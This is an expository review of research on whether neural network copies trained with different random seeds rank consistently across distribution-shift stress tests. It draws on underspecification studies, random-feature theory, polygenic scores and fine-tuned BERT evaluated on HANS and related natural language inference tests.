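# Does a random seed that does well on one stress test do well on others?

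## Seeds, stress tests and the question of correlation

A neural network starts with random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and is trained on examples in a shuffled order. A number called the random seed determines both. Running the same code on the same data with a new seed produces a slightly different model. These models usually score about the same on ordinary test data, but their scores can differ considerably on unfamiliar kinds of data. Researchers have done much less work on the separate question of whether a model that performs well on one unfamiliar kind of data also performs well on another.

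D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark that tests whether a model can name the object in each picture, the copies got 75.9% right, give or take about a tenth of a percentage point. Their accuracy varied more widely on artificially corrupted versions of the photographs.

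Suppose a company wants one of the fifty copies for the cameras on its delivery vans, which will have to drive in snow. It can score every copy on blurred photographs, but it has no photographs of snow. If the copies that do best on blur also tend to do best in snow, the company should take the winner on blur. If the two rankings are unrelated, that copy is no more likely to do well in snow than one picked at random. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plain-language account of the study, draws each copy as a line running across several tests and highlights one in black to show that a score on one test may be a poor guide to the others. A single line can only illustrate that possibility, so measuring how closely scores on two tests are related requires a correlation over all the copies.

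### What the seed controls

The seed can affect a model through its starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Engineers often fine-tune a model that has already been trained, which means training it a little further on new data. Most or all of the starting weights are then the same in every run. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser with six seeds from byte-identical weights, so the seed could act only through data order and dropout. When they retrained four of the seeds with dropout off, 78% of the seed-to-seed standard deviation remained on their main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. That points to data order, but the graphics processors may also have contributed, because the researchers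 did not force them to add numbers in a fixed sequence.

Such small causes can matter because training is unstable at the start. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on.

A "good seed" is shorthand for a seed whose training run produced a model that does well; the number itself has no merit. A seed can have some of the same effects across closely related set-ups, presumably because it fixes the same data order in each. Ginjala and colleagues tested every combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, and the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in their main measure, against 8.3% for compression. For the gaps by gender and by age, compression accounted for more of the variation than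 the seed did. Three seeds are very few, and there is no reason to expect a seed that did well in one project to do well in a different one.

### Stress tests

The usual way to check a model, called the in-distribution test, is to hold back a random part of the data before training and score the model on it afterwards. Because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, a good score doesn't guarantee that the model will do well on data from elsewhere. A stress test checks behaviour that the in-distribution test does not, and D'Amour and colleagues distinguished three designs.

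A stratified test breaks the score down by subgroup. A classifier of skin conditions may have similar overall accuracy across seeds while its accuracy on one skin type varies. A shifted test changes the data, for example by pixelating the photographs or using eye scans from a camera that was absent from training. A contrastive test uses pairs of inputs that differ only in one respect that should not matter, such as the gender of a pronoun in a sentence or the time of day in a medical record, and measures how much the model's output changes between the two.

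These designs produce scores on different scales, and on a contrastive test a higher score is usually worse. Comparing copies across tests therefore requires first converting the scores so that higher is better on every test, and it often works better to compare ranks than raw scores.

### Underspecification

In the journal version of their paper, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The practical worry is that people then treat those models as interchangeable.

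In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate the mechanism with a toy case. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Every true string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every false string had neither property. A network could therefore score perfectly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for the string `())(()`, which has three brackets of each type but closes one before opening it. All 270 networks scored at least 99% on strings like those in the training data. On a thousand strings where the rules disagree, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of the strings.

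Much of that difference came from the design of the networks, because Li and colleagues also varied depth and other settings. But they trained fifteen networks of each design, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders, so they could measure the effect of chance separately. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order often moved the score on the disputed strings by ten points or more, and in the most extreme case by over ninety. Starting weights and data order mattered about equally.

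More data of the same sort would not have helped here. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) distinguishes three sources of multiplicity among good models. Some multiplicity comes from having too few examples and shrinks as the data grow, some is structural and remains with any amount of data, and some reflects practitioners' choices. The bracket case is structural, because another million strings on which both rules agree would not help to choose between them.

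Many failures on new data are not caused by underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues contrasted underspecification with the case of skin-cancer classifiers that rely on surgical ink. Doctors mark suspicious lesions, so ink goes together with cancer in the training photographs, and a model that uses the ink scores better on the in-distribution test than one that ignores it. Retraining with a new seed will not fix this, because using the ink improves predictions on the training data for every copy. In an underspecified pipeline, a better-behaved model with an equally good test score was available, but nothing in the procedure favoured it. Copies that share a fault have similarly low stress-test scores, whereas underspecification makes the scores vary between copies. A real system can easily have both problems.

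Different models can have about equal test error, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one event. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) mentions that he once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) remarks that it became clear only after the large study was complete that Breiman had already included a small version of the experiment. Breiman compared the solutions on ordinary test error and ran no shifted test, so his results don't show which solutions would have held up elsewhere.

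### The protocol

Studies now usually follow the procedure of D'Amour and colleagues. The experimenter retrains one pipeline many times, changing only the seed, and confirms that the copies score nearly the same in-distribution. This rules out the possibility that differences on the stress tests arise simply because some runs went wrong. The experimenter then runs the stress tests on every copy and makes three checks.

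Experimenters can check three things about copies of a model that differ only in their random seed. The first is whether the copies' scores differ more on the stress test than on the in-distribution test. The second is whether in-distribution scores predict stress-test scores, which experimenters measure by correlating the two across copies. If they do, a developer could keep choosing models in the ordinary way. The third is whether the differences are systematic, meaning that the copies have settled on different ways of doing the task and are not just failing on different individual examples. D'Amour and colleagues made these checks for image classifiers, medical imaging, language models, clinical risk prediction and genomics. D'Amour later wrote that scores sometimes varied by an order of magnitude more on stress tests than on the ordinary test.

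The speech recogniser of Ginjala and colleagues is a recent example of the protocol. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks that also supplied the training data, its six copies differed by at most 0.04 percentage points in word error rate. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. Common Voice is harder, and a harder test should widen the differences somewhat, so the researchers divided each standard deviation by the average error rate on the same test. The result was 1.1% for the easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% for the difficult ones and 18.6% for Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains part of the increase, and the change of data explains most of it.

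Test set size did not explain the variation between seeds on the accent test either. When the team enlarged the test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the standard deviation of its gap measure across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. The copy with the best score on LibriSpeech was the worst of the six on Common Voice. With only six copies, this is a single observation and no basis for expecting models that do well on one test to do badly on another.

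### Three quantities

Three numbers summarise experiments of this sort, and writers often slide from one to another.

*Seed spread* is the standard deviation of one test's score across the copies. It measures how much the random seed affects the score on that test.

*Validation-to-stress correlation* is the correlation, across copies, between the in-distribution score and the score on one stress test. It shows whether ordinary model selection would find the copies that do well on that test.

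*Cross-test correlation* is the correlation, across copies, between the scores on two different stress tests. This is the one the van company needs.

There is plenty of evidence that copies of a model trained with different seeds vary widely on a stress test, but little on whether the copies that do well on one test do well on others. Ginjala and colleagues found a large spread that the in-distribution score did not predict, but they did not report whether the copies that did well on Common Voice also did well on Fair-Speech, the other collection they used. The word "underspecification" has also come to refer more to spread. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) represents it as an extra variance term for each method, set at about 0.01 based on published seed-to-seed deviations in medical imaging that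 ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. This suits the paper's aim of examining how often one method only seems to beat another, but a variance on one test cannot show whether the copies keep their order on the next.

This example uses five invented models to show how the quantities can differ. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and rank 1 is the best.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Blur | Snow | Blur rank | Snow rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
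|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.0 | 62 | 39 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 75.9 | 59 | 48 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 75.8 | 56 | 42 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 75.7 | 53 | 36 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 76.1 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The seed spread is about 0.16 points on ordinary photographs and 4.7 points on both blur and snow, thirty times as much. For the cross-test correlation, the usual choice is the Spearman correlation, which looks only at ranks and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). With n models and no ties, the formula is

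ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared rank differences add up to 20, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20)/120 = 0. Both tests separate the models widely, but the two rankings are uncorrelated. A company that picked model A for its handling of blur would get the second-worst model for snow.

The same method gives validation-to-stress correlations of 0 between ordinary photographs and blur, and 0.5 between ordinary photographs and snow. The 0.5 deserves no weight because, with five models, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about 45% of the time, even before allowing for noise in the scores.

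If models A to E score 40.2, 40.1, 40.0, 39.9 and 39.8 on a frost test, the correlation between frost and blur is a perfect 1, even though the frost scores span only 0.4 points. Frost, like blur, has a correlation of 0 with ordinary photographs. Two stress tests can therefore be perfectly correlated with each other even when the in-distribution score predicts neither.

This is why the common finding that in-distribution scores fail to predict stress-test scores does not settle the company's question. Strong correlations between the in-distribution score and two stress tests would force the tests to correlate with each other, but weak ones would not. If both correlations were 0.9, the tests would have to correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. If both are zero, the correlation between the tests can be anything from −1 to 1.

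The company's gain depends on both the spread of the scores and the correlation between the tests. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a copy that scores z standard deviations above average on blur will score, on average, r × z standard deviations above average on snow, where r is the linear correlation between the two tests. The best of fifty copies typically scores about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of one point on snow, choosing the best copy on blur would add about 1.8 points on snow if r were 0.8, and less than half a point if r were 0.2.

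## What simple models predict

A full-sized image classifier has millions of weights, and nobody can calculate in advance how a new seed will change its score on blurred or snowy images. Such calculations are possible for much smaller models. They show how copies trained from different seeds can score the same on ordinary test data but differently on shifted data, and how a copy can do well on one shift without doing well on another. They cannot show how often this happens in practice.

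### A network with a random first layer

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes an analysis of the random-feature network, one of the simplest neural networks whose behaviour depends on a seed. The first of its two layers multiplies the input x, a list of d numbers, by a matrix W of random weights. It then passes each of the N results through a fixed nonlinear function σ, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the N outputs, so the prediction is

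f(x) = a · σ(Wx).

Training adjusts only the second-layer weights a and leaves W as it was drawn. A standard formula gives the best a for a given W and set of n training examples. The seed therefore affects the network only through W.

The analysis lets d, N and n grow towards infinity in fixed proportions, for example with always twice as many neurons as input numbers. In this limit the effects of individual random weights average out. Nearly every draw of W then gives the same in-distribution error, so two such networks could not be distinguished even with unlimited ordinary test data.

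Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, calculated the average squared difference between the predictions of two random-feature networks with the same training data and different W. The networks generally still disagree in the limit. In the paper's formula, the disagreement does go to zero if the width of the first layer, N, becomes infinitely large relative to the number of inputs, d, and the number of examples, n, because every seed then gives effectively the same set of features.

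Treating networks as linear rules shows how a small shift in the test inputs can make two networks with equal error perform differently. This is a fair approximation because in this limit random-feature networks can learn only the linear part of the relation between inputs and answers. A network's error vector, e, is the difference between its slopes and the true slopes. If the test inputs are centred on zero, adding the same small vector δ to all of them raises the average squared error by (δ · e)². The increase is largest when δ points along e and zero when the two are perpendicular.

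D'Amour and colleagues showed that a shift built against one draw of W can harm that network more than an independently drawn one. In the linear picture, an experimenter who knows the first network's weights points δ along its error vector, and the shift harms the second network less if that network's error vector points in a different direction. In an invented example, both networks have an ordinary error of 1, their error vectors are equally long, and the shift adds 2 to the first network's error. If the angle between the vectors is 85 degrees, the shift adds only 2 × cos²(85°), or about 0.015, to the second network's error. At 45 degrees it adds 1. Networks trained on the same data share part of their error, which narrows the angle, and when the first layer is very wide, the difference between the two networks disappears. The shift can also be very small compared with the inputs. If each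 of the d numbers in an input is typically about 1 in size, the input has a length of about √d, so a shift of fixed length becomes negligible by comparison as d grows.

The same reasoning extends to correlations between tests. In an idealised case, fifty draws of W have error vectors that are all perpendicular to one another, and each of fifty shifts is aimed at a different network. On every shift, the targeted network has an error of 3 and the other forty-nine have an error of 1. The network that does worst on one shift therefore has an error of 1 on all the others, and the correlation between any two shifts across the fifty networks is −1/49, or about −0.02. The correlation would be the same if every pair of error vectors were separated by some other shared angle, because each shift would still raise the errors of the other forty-nine networks equally.

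### Shifts that nobody aimed

The shift in the D'Amour study was adversarial: the experimenter inspected the weights and picked the direction that would do the most damage. The result proves that such shifts exist, but it gives no reason to think that fog or a new camera would have a similar effect.

In the same model, a shift chosen without knowledge of the weights increases error much less. If δ points in a random direction, it will be almost perpendicular to every network's error vector, because nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The average increase in error is then 2/d instead of 2. With a thousand input numbers, this is 0.002, and it is about equally small for every network.

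*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) analyses shifts that change how much the inputs vary in each direction. The shifts are chosen without reference to the random weights W. The expected error on the shifted data, averaged over draws of W and of the training set, converges to a fixed value in the high-dimensional limit. Across networks of different widths, all wide enough to fit their training data exactly and trained with no penalty on large weights, the shifted error is an exact linear function of the ordinary error.

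Correlations across models of different sizes can be a bad guide to correlations across seeds. If the errors on two shifts both increase linearly with ordinary error, they also increase linearly with each other, so their correlation across networks of different widths is exactly 1. But networks of the same width trained from different seeds have about the same ordinary error, so the same linear relationships predict about the same error on each shift. The correlation across seeds then depends on the small fluctuations that remain, which could be related in any way.

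A theorem in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) covers linear classifiers that separate two round clouds of points, and a shift that moves the centres of the clouds in a random direction. If a classifier was trained without any information about that direction, its shifted accuracy is nearly a fixed function of its ordinary accuracy. The possible deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and a random displacement of 0.5, the 95% bound on the deviation is less than 0.2 percentage points in 100,000 dimensions. In 100 dimensions it is about 5 points, which is enough for models trained from different seeds to differ noticeably under the shift even when their ordinary accuracy is equal. The relationship can fail in any number of dimensions if an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction.

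Real shifts are not aimed at a particular copy, but they are not drawn evenly from all possible directions either. Blur removes fine detail from every photograph, so it will separate copies if they differ in how much they rely on fine detail. *Accuracy on the Line* added random noise to the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, and plotted noisy against ordinary accuracy for a collection of models. When the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, the straight-line fit had an R² of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect line. When the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs themselves, R² rose to 0.93. Ordinary accuracy can therefore become a poor predictor of accuracy under a shift even without an adversary. These models differed in much more than their seeds, so the figures do not measure seed effects.

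### Polygenic risk scores

The second example in the D'Amour study is a polygenic risk score, a genetic model that uses no neural network. It predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many variants, which are places in the genome where people differ. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so several may carry nearly the same information. Geneticists commonly sort the variants into clusters and use one variant from each. Which one they use makes little difference to accuracy among people like those in the training data.

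D'Amour and colleagues studied scores for intraocular pressure, the fluid pressure inside the eye, using 129 clusters. If each cluster had only two possible representatives, there would be 2¹²⁹ possible scores, or about 7 × 10³⁸. They built 1,000 scores by choosing different representatives. They fitted each score to data from British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database, and tested it on other British participants and on a group they labelled "non-British".

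The 1,000 scores had errors similar to one another on the British test and much more varied errors on the "non-British" one. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.135, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.20. The interval excludes zero, so a score that did well on British participants was slightly more likely to do well on the others, but this is of little practical use. The best of 1,000 scores on the British test would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average on that test. With a correlation this low, it should be less than half a standard deviation better than average on the "non-British" test. A standard rule for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choices among British participants and no better among the rest.

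This experiment varied the model's features, not a random seed, and used only one shifted population. The 0.135 is therefore a correlation between validation and stress-test performance, and it cannot show whether a score that transfers well to one new population also transfers well to another.

In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) examined why scores developed on people of European ancestry lose accuracy in people of African ancestry. For traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, they attributed 70 to 80% of the loss to differences in how common the variants are and in which variants people inherit together. Suppose that one variant affects eye pressure, and that variants P and Q nearly always accompany it in British people. A score can use either P or Q to predict eye pressure. In a second population,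 P still accompanies the variant that affects eye pressure but Q often does not, while in a third, Q still does but P often does not. A score that uses P will do better in the second population, and a score that uses Q will do better in the third.

A complete score contains 129 such choices, and its performance in a population depends on how many of them still work there. The 1,000 scores should rank in much the same order in two populations with similar patterns of inheritance. If the patterns had nothing in common, the rankings would be unrelated.

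These differences between scores are distinct from the general decline in accuracy that affects all of them. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* reports a correlation of −0.95, averaged over 84 traits, between a person's genetic distance from the training sample and the accuracy of the score for that person. Such a decline can lower the accuracy of all 1,000 scores without changing their order.

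Two measures of accuracy can also amount to different tests, even when taken on the same people. In *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues found that the precision of one score for type 2 diabetes (the share of people flagged by the score who have the disease) stayed roughly constant with genetic distance, while its recall (the share of people with the disease whom the score flags) went up.

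### Directions that training leaves free

A short calculation puts both examples into a common form. It is an illustration and does not come from either study. Suppose that every training run ends at a typical set of weights plus a random vector u, which depends on the seed. Let S be the covariance matrix of u: it records how far seeds move the model in each direction, and which movements go together. If u is small, the score on test k changes by about g_k · u, where g_k lists how quickly the score rises as each weight increases. The seed spread of test k is then √(g_k′ S g_k), and the correlation between tests j and k is

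g_j′ S g_k / √((g_j′ S g_j)(g_k′ S g_k)).

The numerator is large when both tests respond to the same movements of the model, provided that seeds actually produce those movements.

Suppose a model has two weights and S is the identity matrix, so seeds move both weights equally and independently. Test A responds along the direction (3, 0), test B along (0, 1) and test C along (2.4, 1.8). Their seed spreads are 3, 1 and 3.

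| Tests | Numerator | Product of the two spreads | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| A and C | 3 × 2.4 + 0 × 1.8 = 7.2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0 × 2.4 + 1 × 1.8 = 1.8 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.6 |

A copy that the seed moves by (1, −1) scores 3 points above average on A, 1 point below on B and 0.6 points above on C.

Tests correlate when they depend on the same free direction, which is a direction the model can move in without much change to its in-distribution score. Some pairs of language tests correlate strongly across copies, possibly because they share a free direction. Tests that depend on separate free directions can each vary widely and still be unrelated, as A and B are.

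The training procedure matters as much as the tests because it determines S, so a correlation measured on one pipeline may not hold for another. If seeds tended to move both weights in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two changes, results on tests A and B would also correlate at 0.9, even though the tests were the same.

The calculation may also explain why in-distribution scores often predict stress-test scores poorly. Training stops near a minimum of the error, where the error is almost flat. A small movement u along a free direction raises the error by an amount proportional to u², whatever the sign of u. A stress-test score that depends on u will rise for one sign and fall for the other. If u and −u are equally likely, the correlation between u and u² is zero, so the in-distribution score would not predict any stress test of this kind.

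All of this assumes that copies end up close together, which is more plausible for fine-tuned copies with shared starting weights than for networks trained from scratch. There is some evidence that the approximation works more widely. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, derived a version for a single prediction. They considered small random changes to a trained network's weights in the directions that hardly affect the training error. The standard deviation of the prediction is approximately proportional to the length of the part of the prediction's gradient that lies in those directions. They noted that similar results hold for the error on a test example, which is closer to a test score.

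To check the idea, Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks on each of several small datasets, varying only the seed, and compared the formula's estimate for each test input with the actual spread of the twenty predictions. The correlation was 0.87 on wine-quality data, 0.76 on two other datasets and 0.50 on noisier diabetes data. The local formula therefore captured much of where separately trained networks disagree. They did not examine whether the networks that did well on one test also did well on another, so their check supports the formula for spread but does not test the one for correlation.

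Two tests can both correlate with a third and still be unrelated to each other, so someone who has measured only some of the correlations may not be able to infer the rest. In the table, test C correlates at 0.8 with A and at 0.6 with B, yet A and B are unrelated. With those two figures, the correlation between A and B could be anything from 0 to 0.96. If the delivery company knew that blur predicts frost and that frost predicts snow, both about this well, it still could not assume that the best copy on blur would be better than average in snow.

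## Fine-tuned BERT on language stress tests

Some of the most detailed evidence on how seeds rank across several tests comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Engineers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text, mostly Wikipedia articles and books. In fine-tuning, they add a small classifier with random starting weights and train the combined model briefly on labelled examples of one task. Pretraining is expensive, so most people download pretrained weights and only do the fine-tuning themselves.

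Pretraining and fine-tuning each use a random seed. The pretraining seed sets the starting weights of the whole network and the order of the unlabelled text. The fine-tuning seed sets the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the labelled examples. Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network share nearly all their starting weights, so one might expect them to end up much alike.

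### A task with shortcuts

Most of this work uses a task called natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". Someone who lives in Carrollton may or may not have a house there, so that pair is neutral. Models are usually trained on the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference collection (MNLI), which also supplies the in-distribution test.

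In MNLI, a hypothesis that repeats many of the premise's words usually follows from it. A model can therefore get many answers right by checking for shared words, with little use of grammar. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a stress test called HANS in 2019 to detect models that do this. It targets three shortcuts, which they called heuristics.

| Heuristic | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
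|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

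For each of three heuristics, HANS has one category of examples where the heuristic gives the right answer and another where it gives the wrong answer. Each of the six categories has five types of sentence. The only possible answers are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that always follows a heuristic scores 100% on that heuristic's first category and 0% on its second.

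### A hundred fine-tunings

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model on MNLI, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples.

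On HANS, the copies differed most in the category where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences that swap subject and object, where the model has to recognize that "The senators mentioned the artist" does not imply "The artist mentioned the senators". It ranged from 4% to 76% on sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". Even the best copy was only slightly better than chance over the whole category, so a seed that did well here did well only relative to the others.

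Accuracy varied much less between copies in the other five categories. In the three where the heuristics give the right answer, the best and worst copies differed by at most five points. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 14% where the subsequence rule fails and from 3% to 24% where the constituent rule fails. However, accuracy on one type of example can vary more than the average for its category. On constituent examples in which the clause follows a word like "unless", it ranged from 14% to 70%.

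The spread can also be small because every copy fails. On passive sentences, such as the lexical-overlap example in the table, no copy got more than 4% right. The copies share this fault, as the skin-cancer classifiers shared a reliance on surgical ink.

McCoy and colleagues report the spread for each category and sentence type but no correlations between them. Within the lexical-overlap category, however, their standard deviations allow a rough estimate. For the five sentence types on which the rule fails, the standard deviations across copies are 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points. The category score is the plain average of the five. If a copy's results on the five types were unrelated, the standard deviation of that average would be

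(1/5) × √(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) ≈ 6.4 points.

If the five scores rose and fell together perfectly, the standard deviation of their average would be (17 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 1)/5 = 13 points. The published figure is 12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8, though the published numbers are rounded, so the true value could be anything from about 0.65 upwards. A copy of BERT that handled swapped subjects and objects well therefore tended to do well on relative clauses and prepositional phrases too.

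### The same copies on different heuristics

That agreement does not hold across heuristics. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, correlated the same hundred models' scores on the different parts of HANS. Models that relied less on the lexical-overlap heuristic tended to score higher on MNLI, while those that relied less on the constituent heuristic tended to score lower on MNLI and on most of the other test sets. Accuracy on the subsequence examples correlated positively with accuracy on both the lexical-overlap and constituent examples.

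To find out why, Juneja and colleagues took the weights of two copies, moved in small steps along the straight line from one to the other, and measured the error on ordinary MNLI data at each step. Between some pairs the error stayed low all the way, and between others it rose to a peak in the middle. On this basis the hundred copies fell into two groups, with low error on paths within each group and a peak on paths between the groups.

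The twelve copies in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the lexical-overlap examples, against 30.1% for the larger group, although the two groups had similar MNLI scores (83.9% and 84.4%). The twelve behaved as if word order did not matter. Copies that did well on the constituent examples tended to belong to this smaller group. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that such copies scored better on those examples because they had failed to learn syntax. To apply the constituent rule, a model has to recognise that "the artist slept" is a complete clause, which a model that ignores grammar will not do.

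If that is right, the same weakness lowers a copy's score on one part of HANS and raises it on another. A developer who picked the copy with the best score on the constituent examples would probably have got one of the worst on the lexical overlap examples. These two kinds of example are also a real case of two tests that both correlate with a third, the subsequence examples, but not with each other.

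For all three heuristics, Juneja and colleagues found that copies with higher accuracy on the examples that break the rule had lower accuracy on those that obey it. This negative correlation has a simpler explanation, which is that a copy that answers "entailment" more often will do better on the examples that obey the rule and worse on those that break it. A single score for the whole of HANS combines the two sets, so some of the variation cancels out.

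Knowing which group a copy belongs to is useful because finding the groups takes only ordinary data. Another measurement that takes only ordinary data is how quickly a model's error rises as its weights move away from their trained values. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several versions of this measurement on McCoy's models and found that none predicted accuracy on HANS, although some researchers expect models to generalise better when the error rises slowly. Juneja and colleagues likewise found that group membership was a far better guide than this kind of measurement.

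### Twelve tests on a hundred copies

The language study in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* comes closest to answering this question, because it correlates scores on many stress tests across copies of a model that differ only in random seed. The researchers pretrained the larger version of BERT (340 million weights) five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each on MNLI twenty times, again changing only the seed. The resulting hundred copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the in-distribution test.

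They ran every copy on HANS and on a suite of tests that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues had published in 2018. Most tests in the suite alter ordinary MNLI examples:

- The antonym test replaces a word with its opposite.
- The spelling test introduces typing errors.
- The word-overlap test adds the empty phrase "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- The negation test adds a similarly empty phrase that contains "not".
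- The length-mismatch test pads the premise with empty phrases.

The numerical-reasoning test uses new questions about quantities. Each of the five altered tests has a "matched" version, which uses the kinds of text that appear in the training data, such as fiction or telephone conversations, and a "mismatched" version, which uses other kinds. These ten versions, HANS and the numerical-reasoning test make twelve tests in total.

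The table gives Spearman correlations across the hundred copies, using the matched version wherever there are two versions. The first column shows correlations between validation and stress-test performance. The other columns show correlations between stress tests, which the study reports to one decimal place.

| | MNLI | Antonym | Length | Negation | Spelling | Word overlap | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
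| Antonym | 0.05 | | | | | | |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 | 0.1 | | | | | |
| Negation | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | | | |
| Spelling | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | | |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| HANS | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

MNLI accuracy is a poor predictor of performance on most of these tests. Spelling is the main exception, with correlations of 0.40 on the matched version and 0.43 on the mismatched one. This makes sense because a misspelt MNLI example is still much like an ordinary one. The correlation of 0.33 for length mismatch looks less reliable, since it is −0.03 on the mismatched version of the same test.

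The highest cross-test correlations are between two versions of the same test. The two antonym tests correlate at 0.8, and so do the two spelling tests. Each pair ranks the copies in much the same order even though the sentences differ, so chance on particular sentences cannot be the only reason these tests have low correlations with other tests. The two length-mismatch tests correlate at only 0.3. A test that correlates so weakly with another version of itself is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other test, so its low correlations are hard to interpret.

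Negation and word overlap have the next highest correlation, 0.4 to 0.5 depending on the versions. Both tests add a meaningless phrase to the hypothesis, so a copy that is easily distracted by such phrases will probably do badly on both. In terms of the two-weight example above, scores on both tests depend on some of the same free directions. Negation also correlates with spelling at 0.3 to 0.4 and with numerical reasoning at 0.3, but the reasons are less obvious.

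HANS is only weakly correlated with the other tests, if at all. Its eleven correlations with them range from −0.1 to 0.2. The correlation with the word-overlap test is only 0.2, even though that test has a similar name and also concerns shared words, so the names of stress tests are not a reliable guide to which ones will rank copies alike.

The correlations between stress tests average about 0.12 across 61 pairs, excluding pairs that are two versions of the same test. Forty-eight of the 61 correlations lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the tests were unrelated and the hundred copies of BERT were fully independent, about 95% of correlations would fall in that range by chance. Five correlations are below zero even after rounding, and the lowest is −0.3, between the matched antonym test and the mismatched length test.

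Choosing a copy by its score on one test helps more on some tests than on others. The best of a hundred copies on one test is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that test. If a developer picks the best copy on negation, it should be a little over one standard deviation above average on word overlap and about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on HANS. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that the copies differ along many separate dimensions. The averages support that conclusion, although the related tests show that the dimensions are not all independent.

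### What pooling five pretrainings does

The hundred copies come from five pretrained models, each fine-tuned twenty times, so they are not independent. A correlation between two stress tests across all hundred copies therefore mixes the correlation across pretrained models with the correlation across fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model.

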